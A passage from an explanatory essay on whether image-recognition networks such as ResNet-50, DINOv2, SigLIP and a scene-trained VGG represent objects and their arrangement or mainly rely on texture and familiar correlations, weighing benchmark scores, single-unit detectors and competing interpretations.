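| DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 77.8% |

The best networks came close to human scores. The low BagNet scores show that details at the seams between pieces aren't enough to find the answer. In ResNet-50, two pictures made of the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal, right up to the last layer. In the later layers of a high-scoring transformer, the two pictures of the same animal had more similar features. Training on repainted photographs greatly raised the preference for shape but hardly raised this score.

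The pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, and networks trained on captioned images from the web were probably trained on more paintings than ResNet-50 was, which could explain part of the gap. Scores also look low because a network must get both pictures right. One that recognized each picture 41% of the time, independently, would score about 17%. Still, ResNet-50 scores well above chance, so it uses arrangement to some extent, while the newer transformers clearly use it a great deal.

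### New classes from a few examples

He and colleagues showed with detectors trained on 1,000 photographs that pretraining reduces the number of examples a network needs. But features for texture or outline would also reduce that number, so this test is the hardest to interpret.

The most telling case is a single unit in the scene-trained VGG network of Bau, Zhu and colleagues, which responded to aeroplanes even though the network's training labels named only places, such as runways and hangars. Without further training, a threshold on the unit's output separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else.

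Something like object content does transfer to a new collection of pictures here, but the result is weaker than it sounds. If the unit were equally accurate on both groups, then among 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, it would usually detect the two aeroplanes but would also wrongly flag about 144 other photographs. The network had also seen aeroplanes before, since its training photographs of airports contained many.

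### Understanding or useful correlations

Those who see the beginnings of understanding in these units can point out that a network trained with only scene labels formed detectors for the things that make up scenes. The network needs these detectors to identify the scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues describe this as breaking a hard problem into simpler ones.

They found something similar in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they switched on its "door" units, the network added doors of a fitting size and style to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. The network must therefore have captured some of the relations between things in a scene, although it generates pictures rather than classifying them.

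On the opposing view, a snow unit detects whatever usually accompanies the label "ski resort", and it matches snow only in ordinary photographs. Fingers holding a tench are as useful to a network for identifying the fish as its fins are, and training does not distinguish between the two. Brendel and Bethge argue that neither the networks' design nor their training sufficiently encourages them to learn how the parts of a picture depend on one another.

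The evidence favours the second view for convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs. Their upper layers carry information about objects and scenes, and their predictions depend on it, but this information depends closely on familiar appearances and only to a limited extent on arrangement. The first view has more support for transformers trained on captions or without labels, at least regarding arrangement.

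Neither view settles how much object units speed up learning on a new subject, because the experiments removed units only after training. A more direct test would remove the dog and bird units from an animal network before fine-tuning it on landscapes, and compare how much this slows learning with the effect of removing the same number of texture units.
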